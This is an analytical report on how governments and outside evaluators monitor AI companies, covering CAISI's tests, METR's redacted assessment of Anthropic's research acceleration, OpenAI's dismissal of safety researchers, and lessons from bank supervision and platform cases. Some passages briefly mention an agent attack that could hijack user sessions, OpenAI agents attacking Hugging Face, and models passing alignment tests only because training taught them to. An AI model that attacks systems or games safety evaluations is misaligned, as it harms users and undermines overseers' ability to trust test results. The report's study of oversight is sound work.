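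Legal procedure gives companies some protection against arbitrary or excessive demands. The FTC's commissioners voted 3–0 for the chatbot study, a company can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow a civil investigative demand, and the agency needs a court order to force compliance. These safeguards don't help the public if an agency never requests information.

Defenders reply that governments can still respond by using published findings and general law. A report can give legislators, courts and other agencies evidence they couldn't have collected themselves, even if the body that wrote it takes no action. On the day the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI, for example, a group of state attorneys general sued the company for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. They sued under consumer protection law, so they didn't need a user threshold or an AI statute.

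The reply is strongest when the authority can also intervene quickly, as in Italy, and weaker when action depends on a report that takes years, because a fast-growing service can become several times larger before anyone acts on the findings. General law is also poorly suited to harms that don't fit an existing offence, such as a gradual shift in what people believe.

An authority could ask every AI provider the same short set of questions each year and publish the combined results. A regular schedule would remove some of the authority's discretion without delaying questions until a company becomes large. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, suggest data such requests could cover, including the number of users, the volume of use in each industry and region, and the purposes for which people use AI. They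 warn that the figures could reveal business opportunities to competitors, and that user data need privacy protection. But in other industries, full confidentiality has allowed commercial interests to conflict with public safety.

The UK's statistics office can already require businesses to answer surveys under the Digital Economy Act 2017, and Stein and colleagues propose this as a framework for AI. In the US, the White House budget office can approve a set of questions for up to three years. An agency that went through the slow approval process once could therefore question every AI provider, including those too small to appear in a study of nine companies, each year until the approval expired.

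## Monitoring by agreement with the companies

Subpoenas and information requests usually arrive after something has gone wrong. Most of what outsiders know about unreleased models comes from companies that agreed to let them look. This voluntary monitoring takes four main forms:

| Form | What outsiders get | Who controls publication | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by government institutes | Access to major models before and after release | The institute and the company | Voluntary agreements |
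| Company risk reports | The company's assessment of its own models | The company | Voluntary at first, now partly a duty in California |
| Usage data | Statistics on users and conversations | The company | Voluntary, apart from EU user counts |
| Outside evaluators | Internal data, tools and interviews | The evaluator, subject to the company's redactions | Agreement with the company |

### Tests by government institutes

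The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023, tests models that companies choose to submit. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements give it access to each company's major new models before and after release, and provide for joint research and feedback on safety. It did not mention any power to delay a release when it announced them. In July 2025, the British government signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covers closer work with the UK institute. The memorandum is also voluntary and not legally binding.

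Cooperation can make the tests much better. In July 2025, OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's staff learned how the system worked and then attacked the released product. They found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and combined them into an attack that succeeded about half the time. The attack could have let an intruder take over a user's session. OpenAI reported fixing both vulnerabilities within one business day.

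The American agreements also outlasted the legal requirement to report large training runs. President Trump revoked that requirement in January 2025, but CAISI was still testing OpenAI's products that summer.

### Risk reports and usage data

Anthropic publishes periodic reports on the risks of its own models. The second, a 186-page report from August 2026, covers February to July. It disclosed that a gap in one of the company's classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests, went unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz credits the company with revealing a lot that it didn't have to, on the assumption that it isn't silently omitting the worst.

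Outside reviewers can test part of that assumption. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed a section of the first report, from February, with access to some unpublished material. In that section, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since, including its own tests of the model.

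Companies publish less about how people use their products. Since February 2025, Anthropic has released statistics on the kinds of work people do with Claude. OpenAI also voluntarily published an estimate of how many users show signs of a mental health emergency, and it decided what counted as a sign and when to publish.

Companies publish even basic user numbers irregularly. Anyone relying on OpenAI's announcements in 2026 had to wait from February to September to learn that growth had picked up after the winter slowdown. For ChatGPT search in the EU, by contrast, the Digital Services Act defines who counts as a user and sets how often the numbers must be reported.

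### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough voluntary inspection so far took place in the autumn of 2026, when METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had earlier read both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but it admitted that its practices at the time would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

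The new assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a year's work for one person, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the team did not ask to try the unreleased models.

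METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It added that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not be surprising. The published evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmark scores:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
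| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other analytical choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The last figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

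Access to internal models made a large difference in judging the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The scores of unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. A regulator that watched only product launches would have had little evidence of a lasting acceleration.

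METR also compared the public August risk report with the private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace, according to Brinsa. In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup factor was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

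The public wording was therefore defensible but understated the acceleration. The difference matters because Anthropic's own safety policy includes a doubling of the pace in its test for accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That correction reached the public 12 weeks after the August report. At twice the old pace, Anthropic's models would have improved as much in those 12 weeks as they used to in 24.

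### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

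Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how a laboratory doubled its pace would help its rivals do the same. But a company could also give this reason to hide something embarrassing, and only METR can tell whether Anthropic is doing so.

Outsiders can check whether the published numbers are consistent. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, did this without having seen the redacted material, although Cotra works at METR. Progress comes from more training compute and better methods. If compute accounts for between a third and a half of progress and keeps growing as before, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Researchers' work must speed up even more, because experiments also need computing power. Cotra estimates that it must become about 4 to 9 times as fast, or perhaps 10 times once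 the easiest ideas are gone.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times as fast, which is close to Cotra's estimate. But METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's calculation assumes the doubling it would need to prove. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking AI was the main cause.

Redactions on this scale are avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report states that, apart from the redactions it notes, none of the companies redacted anything important to its conclusions. Research speed is probably a more sensitive subject because the same facts that reveal a risk also reveal a competitive advantage.

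### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, allegedly for passing confidential material to an outside AI safety group. In an open letter a week later, the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied mishandling sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

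OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details of what they had done.

Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter said that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

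Parts of both accounts could be true, because an employee can have permission to speak to an evaluator and still share something the company has forbidden. An outsider would need to see the messages, OpenAI's policies and its terms with METR to settle the matter. The researchers also said they worried that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly. Nobody has measured such an effect, but it could occur even if OpenAI acted in good faith, because cautious staff will say less if they can't tell which conversations with an evaluator could get them dismissed.

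### What companies give and what they can withhold

A cooperative company can provide information that most regulators would not know to request. METR received training metrics, forecasts for a future model and time with the researchers who could explain them. It published an estimate 12 weeks after starting work. The EU's AI Office has taken longer over its formal requests, but METR's task was easier because it dealt with one willing company and did not have to prepare a legal case.

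Voluntary access can also begin before a release, when the company can still easily change the model. It is unclear whether the AI Office's powers cover models that a company has not yet placed on the market.

Anthropic extended METR's access in mid-October, while the assessment was still under way. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, but that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

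Critics doubt that such an arrangement can restrain a company. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and lacks independence, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

METR was nevertheless willing to publish unwelcome findings about Anthropic's reports. This partly answers the objection that METR lacks independence, but it still lacks authority. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR would have no legal way to regain access, and the public would lose its next findings.

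METR also cannot assess a company that refuses. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments, but not xAI or any Chinese developer. If careless companies are the least likely to invite inspection, the published assessments will make the industry look safer than it is.

A company need not act on what an evaluator finds, and no rule required Anthropic to respond to METR's assessment. Five days after the assessment, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. But it had already told investors that it might soon meet it, so the assessment may not have prompted the declaration.

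### Proposals to turn access into a duty

Independent audits are the most developed proposal. In early 2026, Brundage and colleagues described four levels of assurance for frontier AI audits. The first is a time-limited review, and the fourth is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

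Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks people are discussing audits before the science can support them. Auditors need claims they can check, but companies rarely make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. A model may do well on an alignment test because training taught it to pass that test. Cotra would rather see the evidence published so that researchers can develop standards.

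This is a good reason not to treat an audit as proof that a model is safe, but it is a weaker objection to audits of narrower questions, such as whether a company's public report matches its private one. METR answered that question about the August report even though the science of risk is not settled.

Lawmakers have adopted only some of these ideas:

| Proposal | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
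| Annual independent audits | Law in Illinois, starting in 2028; part of the FRONTIER Act, still a bill |
| Outside evaluation of models with systemic risk | In the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, with exceptions |
| Public account of outside evaluators' role | Law in California for large frontier developers |
| Regular summaries of risks from internal use | Law in California, where developers send them to the state |
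| Whistleblower protection | Law in California; EU protection covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026; a US federal bill dates from May 2025 |

California's whistleblower protection might not have helped in a dispute like the one at OpenAI. It covers employees whose work concerns critical safety risks. It protects what they tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with authority over the problem, but not what they tell an outside evaluator. A legislature could extend it to what they tell evaluators the company has invited in, which would protect employees without letting them give trade secrets to anyone they chose.

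A law could similarly let a company redact sensitive evidence from the public version of an assessment but require it to give a regulator the full version. Mowshowitz supports a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would force disclosure once, from one company. A standing duty would also cover later assessments, though companies might then invite fewer evaluators unless the law made assessments compulsory.

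## What bank supervision shows about triggers and discretion

Since 1991, US law has required regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels. This rule has the longest record of any mandatory trigger, and much of that record is discouraging. Between 2006 and 2010, 270 banks fell below these levels and then failed, and every failure cost the deposit insurance fund money. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in 2023 without coming near the trigger. In most of these cases, supervisors had seen problems at least a year earlier.

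### Why Congress limited the discretion to wait

When a US bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors, generally up to $250,000 each, from a fund that banks pay into. Leaving a weak bank open may give it time to recover, but if it keeps losing money, the cost to the fund grows. After many savings institutions failed in the 1980s, critics accused regulators of waiting too long.

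*Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 72 cases of banks that had trouble meeting minimum capital standards. In about half, supervision neither increased the bank's capital nor fixed the underlying problem. Regulators could choose among many enforcement actions and preferred to work with banks informally. GAO judged that they could and should have taken stronger action in 37 of the cases. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers. The comparison is observational, but if regulators saved those powers for the weakest banks, it understates how well the powers worked.

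In 1991, GAO proposed a "tripwire system" that would force regulators to respond to specific unsafe practices. But the law Congress passed that December tied its strictest requirements to capital. Another section of the law covered matters such as management, pay and loan quality, but Congress gave regulators wide latitude in applying that section in 1994, and they have rarely used the section since.

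### Prompt corrective action

A bank's capital is what remains after subtracting its debts from its assets. If a bank has $100 million in assets and owes $92 million to depositors and other creditors, its capital is $8 million, and it can lose 8% of its assets before it is unable to repay everyone. The 1991 law sorts banks into five categories by capital and requires harsher measures in each lower one, a system called prompt corrective action. These levels applied during the 2008 crisis:

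| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Capital as a share of total assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | No dividend that would leave the bank undercapitalised |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | The same |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Under 4% | A plan to restore capital, and limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Under 3% | Stronger measures, such as a forced sale of shares or the dismissal of managers |
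| Critically undercapitalised | Any level | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Closure or another approved measure within 90 days |

A bank that falls short on any one ratio drops into the lower category. Under *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o* (GovInfo), an undercapitalised bank generally has 45 days to submit its plan. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank's average assets may not grow from one quarter to the next. It also can't open branches, buy other companies or enter a new line of business without approval.

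Once a bank is critically undercapitalised, the regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver, who winds the bank up, or a conservator, who runs it. The regulator may do something else only if it explains in writing why that would be better and the FDIC agrees. That decision lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes it again. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised, on average, in the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the category, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The only exception is for a bank that is solvent and improving, if the heads of the regulator and the FDIC both certify that they do not expect it to fail.

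Regulators can therefore still wait, but only for a limited time, and only with written reasons and a second agency's consent. The EU's Digital Services Act has no such mechanism, so the European Commission could take ten months over ChatGPT without having to justify the delay. The bank statute also lets regulators be stricter. If they find an unsafe practice, they can treat a bank much as if it were one category lower.

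### What happened in the 2008 crisis

GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) traced all 569 banks that fell into one of the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010:

| Situation at the end of the period | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
| Dissolved with little or no loss to the fund | 46 |
| Open and on neither list | 30 |

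The median failed bank in this group cost the fund 27.7% of its assets, although closing a bank that still has 2% equity should cost the fund very little. If a bank reports $100 million in assets and $98 million in debts, a $27.7 million loss to the fund means the assets were really worth only about $70 million. Reported capital can be overstated by this much because the bank may not yet have recorded losses on problem loans.

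Banks often declined too fast for a graduated response. Nearly half of the failures came after at most two quarters of undercapitalisation, and 40% of the 270 banks skipped the mildest stage. Another 25 banks failed without crossing any trigger. They were generally larger, and their median cost to the fund was similar, at 29.1% of assets.

GAO used a regression to compare losses at failed banks that had and had not gone through prompt corrective action, controlling for their prior financial condition. The process was associated with losses 1 to 3 percentage points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison covers only banks that failed, so it can't show whether the triggers kept others from failing. FDIC officials told GAO that banks hold extra capital to avoid reaching the triggers. They also said the 90-day period gives potential buyers time to inspect a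 failing bank and leads to higher bids.

According to GAO, capital is a late signal because trouble with loans, earnings or management usually appears first. The banking agencies' inspectors general largely agreed. In its report's headings, the Federal Reserve OIG (2011) states that regulators had applied the triggers appropriately, and attributes the poor results to the triggers' reliance on capital and the severity of the downturn.

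### Statistical models of bank failure

To see whether other measures would have given more notice, GAO built a logit model, which estimates the probability of an event from several variables at once. It used five ratios that researchers had linked to bank failures in the 1990s: capital, earnings, nonperforming loans, easily sold securities and reliance on large certificates of deposit. GAO added an index of how heavily a bank's lending was concentrated in a few sectors. The table shows how a difference of one standard deviation, roughly a typical gap between banks, changed the estimated risk:

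| Difference from the average bank | Chance of failing within a year |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| More nonperforming loans | 7.8% |
| More concentrated lending | 3.7% |
| More securities | 2.3% |

In early 2008, the model assigned an average failure risk of about 20% to banks that later failed without crossing a capital trigger, and about 3% to healthy banks. It therefore identified banks that the triggers missed. But at a 20% risk, four in five such banks would survive the year, which justifies an early examination but not closure. GAO also fitted the model to the crisis it was trying to explain, so the same weights might predict a later crisis less accurately. For example, the model's concentration index partly reflected heavy lending on commercial property, the sector in trouble in that crisis.

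One study that GAO cites also found that most banks with a significant risk of failure between 1984 and 1989 would not have counted as undercapitalised under the later law. *Fixing prompt corrective action* (Kupiec, 2016) proposed a ratio based on nonperforming assets as an early warning that both regulators and depositors could use.

Better signals would have helped only if regulators had acted on them. Of 252 banks that failed between 2008 and September 2010, 82.5% had been on a regulator's watch list in the two years before failing, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Yet of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, regulators took no enforcement action against half until the last 180 days before failure. For later failures, that share fell to about 22%, which suggests that regulators learned during the crisis.

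### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

SVB served mostly technology and life sciences companies, many of which kept far more in their accounts than the FDIC insures. It invested much of their deposits in long-term bonds, whose value falls when interest rates rise. Between 2019 and 2021 its assets grew by 198%, compared with 33% at the median bank in its peer group.

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), which was SVB's main federal supervisor, reviewed its own conduct seven weeks after the collapse. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* and the chapters behind it give this sequence:

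| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | The Fed raises its threshold for stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion |
| February 2021 | SVB moves into the programme for large banks |
| June 2021 | Its average assets pass $100 billion, which starts the transition to stricter rules |
| November 2021 | Supervisors issue six findings on liquidity, the bank's ability to meet withdrawals |
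| May 2022 | They issue three findings on the board, internal audit and risk management |
| July 2022 | Stricter liquidity rules begin, and SVB fails its own stress tests |
| August 2022 | Supervisors downgrade SVB for the first time since at least 2017 |
| 8 March 2023 | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital |
| 9 March 2023 | Customers withdraw more than $40 billion |
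| 10 March 2023 | California's regulator closes the bank |

A procedure that allows 90 days for a decision is of little use when a bank run takes two days, as SVB's did. SVB's managers expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Together with the first day's withdrawals, that would have been about 85% of all deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days in 2008.

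SVB's capital levels did not show that the bank was in trouble. At the end of 2022, its parent company had a main capital ratio of 12%, above the average for banks of its size, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). Prompt corrective action, which is triggered by low capital, never applied, and the failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $20 billion. A common measure of stable funding was also misleading, because it counted SVB's large uninsured accounts as dependable.

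SVB's managers also changed the assumptions behind their risk measurements when they didn't like the results. The bank had exceeded its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it dealt with a breach by assuming that deposits would stay at the bank longer, which didn't reduce the actual risk. After it failed its liquidity tests that summer, it switched to less conservative assumptions for those tests too.

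A fixed transition period favours the fastest-growing banks, which become largest before the rules apply. The higher threshold set in 2018 delayed stricter supervision of SVB by at least three years. After SVB crossed it, the main liquidity rules took another 13 months to apply, and the Federal Reserve would not have run its first stress test of the bank until 2024. When SVB failed, it had $212 billion in assets, more than twice the threshold, and some of the most important requirements had not yet taken effect.

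Supervisors did not prepare as SVB approached the threshold. Scheduled supervision hours for the bank fell by over 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had held back in part because senior officials worried about supervisors "pulling forward" the large-bank requirements. They described the result as a "cliff effect". The Fed waited until SVB had changed supervisory programmes to put together a new team of about 20 people, up from eight, which then needed months to form its own view. The Federal Reserve OIG (2023) likewise found that supervision had not evolved as SVB grew and became more complex.

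**Supervisors saw many of the problems but acted slowly.** Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. The new supervisory team hesitated to downgrade a bank that the previous team had just rated satisfactory. Staff also felt pressure to gather more evidence before criticising a bank. In 2022 they began drafting an informal agreement that would have committed SVB to fixing its problems, but they had not delivered it when the bank failed more than seven months later.

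### GAO's case for measurable escalation

In its March 2024 report, GAO blamed part of this delay on the Fed's procedures. Examiners had to weigh ten factors before recommending enforcement, including the number and importance of a bank's open findings, but the procedures didn't specify how many findings were too many. Fed officials replied that discretion lets examiners adapt to each bank and to new risks. In work GAO cited, the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, argued that rules can set a minimum while discretion deals with what the rules miss. The Fed accepted GAO's recommendation to adopt clearer procedures with measurable criteria.

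The number of open findings would be a crude criterion. SVB had 31, of which 13 concerned information technology and data and only one concerned the modelling of interest-rate risk. A bank with disorganised computer systems could therefore reach the limit before one with a dangerous balance sheet.

The FDIC uses a time-based trigger. Since August 2023, its examiners have had to consider escalating to enforcement when a bank repeats a serious problem or leaves it uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle. Signature Bank, which failed two days after SVB, had liquidity problems that the FDIC first raised in 2018. The new procedure would have required examiners to consider escalation as early as 2019. The FDIC took enforcement action only the day before the bank failed. The procedure did not compel examiners to escalate, although the FDIC told GAO that it planned to make escalation mandatory.

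GAO also asked Congress to consider triggers based on matters other than capital, such as interest-rate risk, concentration and poor management. It had recommended something similar to the regulators in 2011, but they decided against it. FDIC officials saw some merit in the idea but noted that the factors behind the last crisis may be irrelevant to the next. Congress had already told the Fed to set early intervention standards for large banks, using a range of forward-looking measures. The Fed proposed a rule in 2012 but never finished it. In a second report, from November 2024, GAO added that the Fed's lack of enforceable standards on governance and risk management may also have delayed forceful action against SVB.

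### Whether stricter rules would have stopped the run

The Fed's review attributed the failure partly to the looser rules of 2018 and 2019. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, disputed this and pointed to inflation and the Fed's own tightening of financial conditions. The review itself said that higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

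The Fed's figures partly support the sceptics. Under the earlier rules, SVB would have had to hold enough liquid assets for 30 days of stress, and in February 2023 it would have been about $14 billion short. Another $14 billion would have covered roughly a third of the withdrawals on 9 March, and a tenth of what managers expected to lose over two days. The earlier rules would also have counted unrealised losses on some of SVB's bonds against its capital, but its capital ratio would still have been 10.4%. SVB might even have avoided these rules by keeping its foreign business below the $10 billion threshold.

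Stricter rules could have mattered more in the years before the run. Under them, SVB would have faced annual stress tests from 2020 and published its liquidity ratio every quarter, giving managers, investors and supervisors reasons to question its balance sheet while there was time to change it. This benefit is less certain than the calculations about the run itself, because a stress test would have exposed the problem only if its scenario included a sharp rise in interest rates. The most plausible missed opportunity was in late 2021 and 2022, when supervisors had documented SVB's weak liquidity planning and could have used existing powers to demand faster fixes.

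### Looser supervision in 2025 and 2026

The Fed has since moved towards lighter supervision. In November 2025 it changed its rating system so that a large bank with one of its three ratings at "Deficient-1" can still be "well managed", a status that affects its freedom to expand. SVB received one "Deficient-1" rating out of three in August 2022. In June 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, completed a reorganisation of its bank oversight unit, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* (2026).

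If supervisors had focused on financial risks, their one finding on SVB's interest-rate models might have stood out from the 13 on technology and data. But that focus could also lead supervisors to discount weak management, which GAO regards as an early sign of trouble.

Bowman announced a further overhaul in October 2026. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Fed will divide supervision into five regions, each under one leader, and plans to raise the size at which tougher standards begin. Raising it is defensible because a threshold fixed in dollars covers more banks as the economy grows, much as a fixed compute threshold covers more models over time. But SVB's assets doubled about every 15 months, and for a bank growing that fast, doubling the threshold would delay stricter supervision by about 15 months. The Fed could offset this delay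 by shortening the transition or starting preparations earlier.

### What carries over to AI providers

Banking regulators have advantages that AI regulators lack. Capital is a late signal, but every bank calculates it by common rules and reports it every quarter. No comparable measure of soundness exists for an AI provider. GAO could also test its early warning signs against more than 8,000 banks and 295 failures. Nobody can fit a similar model for AI, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and no agreed definition of failure. Any early trigger for AI will therefore rest more on judgment.

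Another difference is that bank examiners have a legal right to a bank's records, and the Fed assigns a dedicated team to each large bank. METR's team at Anthropic was there by agreement and was much smaller than the Fed's 20-person team at SVB. But access does not guarantee timely action, since the Fed's team had full legal powers and still acted too late.

Bank regulators can also close a bank without cutting off its customers, because the FDIC insures deposits and can sell the business to another bank. AI regulators have no equivalent, so withdrawing a popular model would disrupt everyone who relied on it. If the model's files were public, people could also keep running it. An AI regulator would probably hesitate even longer than a bank regulator to use its strongest power, which makes the milder measures more important.

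Several of those measures would transfer easily. A time limit on uncorrected findings doesn't require a general measure of soundness. If an auditor found a serious gap in a provider's software for blocking dangerous requests, and it was still there a year later, the law could require the regulator to issue an order or publish its reasons for not doing so. An agency could also assign staff to a provider once it reached half the threshold, so that they already knew the company when the stricter duties began.

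The limit on growth may be the most useful model for services that spread quickly. An undercapitalised bank can stay open but can't expand until its regulator accepts a credible plan. An AI law could similarly let a provider that had missed a safety deadline keep serving its existing users but not sign up new ones. This would be a conditional version of the speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose. It would also reverse SVB's incentive, because delay would limit the company's growth.

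## Case histories of online platforms

Like Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, regulators of online platforms have often had the legal power to act long before they used it. The table compares six cases. The Facebook and Google cases fall under competition law, and the others fall under the EU's Digital Services Act. Temu is an online marketplace, Grok is the chatbot built into the social network X, and TikTok Lite is a version of TikTok that rewarded people for watching videos.

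| Case | When the signal was visible | When the regulator had power | When it acted | What could still change by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp | 2012 and 2014, when US officials reviewed the deals | At both reviews | Sued in late 2020, lost in November 2025 | Only a break-up of apps that had spent years under one owner |
| Google Shopping | By November 2010 | Throughout | Decision in June 2017, upheld in September 2024 | How Google ranks results, but not the visitors its rivals had lost |
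| Temu | By May 2024 | Stricter duties from about October 2024 | Case opened in October 2024, fine in May 2026 | Future sales, but not unsafe goods already sold |
| Grok on X | By January 2026 | Since 2023 | Case opened on 26 January 2026, no findings listed by 6 November | The image tool, but not images already in circulation |
| TikTok Lite | April 2024 | Since 2023 | April 2024 | Nearly everything, because the feature was new |
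| Stripchat | After a year below 45 million users | At that point | Stricter status ended in May 2025 | The Commission can designate it again if it grows |

ChatGPT was above the EU's threshold for more than a year before the Commission designated it. Regulators already had authority over most of the companies in the table when the problems became visible, so the delay has causes other than a lack of authority.

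### Instagram and WhatsApp

Facebook bought Instagram, then a small but growing photo-sharing service, in 2012, and the messaging app WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC reviewed both deals and let them proceed. Its commissioners voted 5–0 to close the Instagram investigation, but the agency told the companies that closing it did not mean no violation had occurred, according to Mallesons' *Federal Trade Commission allows Facebook’s Instagram acquisition to go ahead* (2012). At the end of 2020, the FTC sued Facebook (now Meta), arguing that it had bought both apps to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking".

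The eight-year wait changed what the FTC had to prove. It sued Meta under the law against monopolisation, which requires proof that the company is a monopolist, whereas a challenge to a purchase under the Clayton Act, which covers mergers, does not. The statute the FTC used to seek a court order covers only violations that are happening or about to happen. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) therefore required it to prove that Meta was a monopolist at the time of the trial, not just in 2012 or even 2020.

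Delay is only part of the explanation, because the Clayton Act also applies to completed purchases. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC’s Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025) notes that the court's finding would not have defeated a case under that Act. The FTC may have thought monopolisation law was more favourable to claims about small, emerging rivals.

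By 2025 the social media market had changed substantially. TikTok entered the US in 2018 and had more than 170 million monthly users there by early 2025. Meta copied its format, in which an algorithm selects short videos by strangers for each viewer. In an experiment, Instagram users with this feature spent 48% more time in the app than those without it. Americans now spend only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at content from friends.

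The judge also considered what people did when an app was unavailable. When Facebook and Instagram went down in October 2021, use of TikTok and YouTube rose more than use of Snapchat, which the FTC considered a closer rival. After India banned TikTok in 2020, people there used Meta's apps more. The judge concluded that the apps compete, and that Meta therefore had about 30% of the time people spend on them. Its share was 54% if YouTube was excluded, still below the 65% or more that US courts usually require for a monopoly.

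The judge preferred time spent to user numbers because most people use several free apps, so counting users makes the apps look similar in size. User thresholds for AI have the same weakness, since a person who asks a chatbot one question a month can count as much as one who talks to it for three hours a day, even though the second person is far more exposed to its influence.

The FTC also tried to show directly that Meta had exploited its users. Since the apps are free, the agency argued that more advertising amounted to a higher price. But people who saw no advertisements on Facebook spent only 7% more time there, and the judge found that the advertisements had become more relevant and the apps had improved. Many chatbots are also free, so a regulator that relied on competition law against an AI provider could have similar trouble proving harm.

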